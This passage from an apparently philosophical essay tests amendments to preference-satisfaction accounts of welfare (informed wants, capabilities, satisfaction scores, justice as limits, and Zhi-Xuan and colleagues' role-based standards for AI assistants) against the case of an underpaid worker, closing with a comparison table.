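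A profile would also record that the underpaid worker can buy less on 60 than on 100, however she feels about it. The campaign would give her no new capability, and it would probably count as manipulation.

The harder case is a worker who lives comfortably on 60. Suppose her employer keeps the 40 it owes her and gives it to a new clinic, where it does more for the townspeople's capabilities than it would have done for hers. Nobody falls below a floor, and Ruan allows trade-offs above the floors. The town may be better off, but the employer has paid for the clinic with her money. Ruan does distinguish creating value from extracting it, and mentions uncompensated labour as a form of extraction, so careful assessors might object. But they would first have to know what her labour should have earned, and they can't get that figure from a list of capabilities.

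### What satisfaction scores still reveal

Lists of capabilities can also miss misery. Suppose the employer starts paying the worker in full, but her new foreman humiliates her every day. Her wage, health and qualifications all look better than before, but her satisfaction falls from 9 to 4. Researchers who use satisfaction data can reply to Sen and Nussbaum that a list covers only the troubles someone thought to include, while a general question about a person's life can pick up others. Someone with depression, for example, like the people Layard wanted therapy to reach, may have a good income, a vote and plenty of friends.

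The evidence on adaptation also supports these researchers, since the answers of Germans who fell into poverty and of people living on the pavement in Calcutta did show that something was wrong. A government that stopped asking because some deprived people adapt would lose the answers of those who have not adapted.

Asking people also respects them as what Nussbaum calls "active and striving beings". Ruan keeps subjective reports as one kind of evidence, alongside health records, administrative data and ecological measures.

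A low satisfaction score is therefore a good reason to check for problems, even if everything on the list looks fine. There may be none, since people with very high hopes can be dissatisfied with excellent treatment.

### Limits that no gain can offset

The remaining amendment lets the manager pursue satisfaction only after she has met people's claims:

maximise total satisfaction, provided that pay ≥ what is owed, for every worker.

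It expresses the view that a victim's contentment does not cancel a wrong, and it is also the move to rights that Goodin thought premature. Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, came to think this move necessary after years of judging policies by how well they satisfied preferences. Nussbaum quotes his admission that this approach could provide an economic justification for discriminating against "despised minorities".

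Under this rule, the manager can't substitute the campaign for pay, however cheap or effective it is. She must pay 100 to the worker who knows the facts and has given up, to the Stoic, to the worker who never expected more than 60, and to the one whose money would have gone to the clinic. The rule gets all these cases right because it sets the wage at 100 directly, while the other amendments base a fair wage on what people want, feel or can do.

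Someone therefore has to supply the right figure for a fair wage. If the law defines it as the going rate for women's work, and that rate is 60, an employer who pays 60 already complies. The rule also gives no guidance when there isn't enough money, as with the labour inspector who had time for only one case. If 200 workers are each short 40 a week, a manager with only 1,000 to spend could bring 25 of them up to full pay or give all 200 an extra 5, but neither option meets the condition.

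Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different alternative to satisfying preferences. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They argue that developers already do something like this, because people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether the replies are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy them. For a general assistant, the relevant standard is what a good assistant would do. That includes respecting people's values, not manipulating people, and helping them make informed choices without deciding for them.

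If the worker asked such an assistant whether to forget about the 40, it would tell her what she could claim and how, and leave the decision to her. This is gentler than a fixed limit and suits a claim she is entitled to waive. A payroll program has a different role, and its standard might be to pay people what their employer owes them, whether or not they ask.

The negotiation is the weak point, because workers who have adapted to 60 may agree to a standard that keeps them there, especially if their employer takes part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a system could harm most and, in cases of serious disagreement, perhaps giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would protect a frustrated worker, but a resigned one may hardly object at all. Her interests would then depend on another participant being willing to argue that she is due 100.

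The table applies each amendment to a worker who hoped for 100 and whom a campaign could persuade to accept 60.

| Amendment | View it expresses | Result for the worker | Case it still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only informed wants | Welfare is getting what one would want with the facts | Supports full pay if her contentment depends on ignorance | She knows the facts and has given up |
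| Discount satisfaction that isn't autonomous | Autonomy matters as well as satisfaction | Supports full pay if the discount is large enough | A Stoic who chose to want less |
| Use earlier wants, or require approval before and after | People have authority over how their wants develop | Supports full pay | Someone who never hoped for more than 60 |
| Measure over a longer period | Wellbeing is how a life goes over time | Supports pressing for full pay if she is likely to win and the period is long enough | Someone who adapts completely |
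| Limit influence on preferences | Shaping people's wants is wrong in itself | Rules out the campaign but doesn't require full pay | An honest adviser who raises her hopes |
| Measure capabilities | What matters is what people can do and be | Counts the missing 40 as a loss | A comfortable worker whose 40 pays for a clinic |
| Treat claims of justice as limits | Contentment doesn't cancel a wrong | Requires full pay | Too little money for every claim, or a wrong figure for what is owed |
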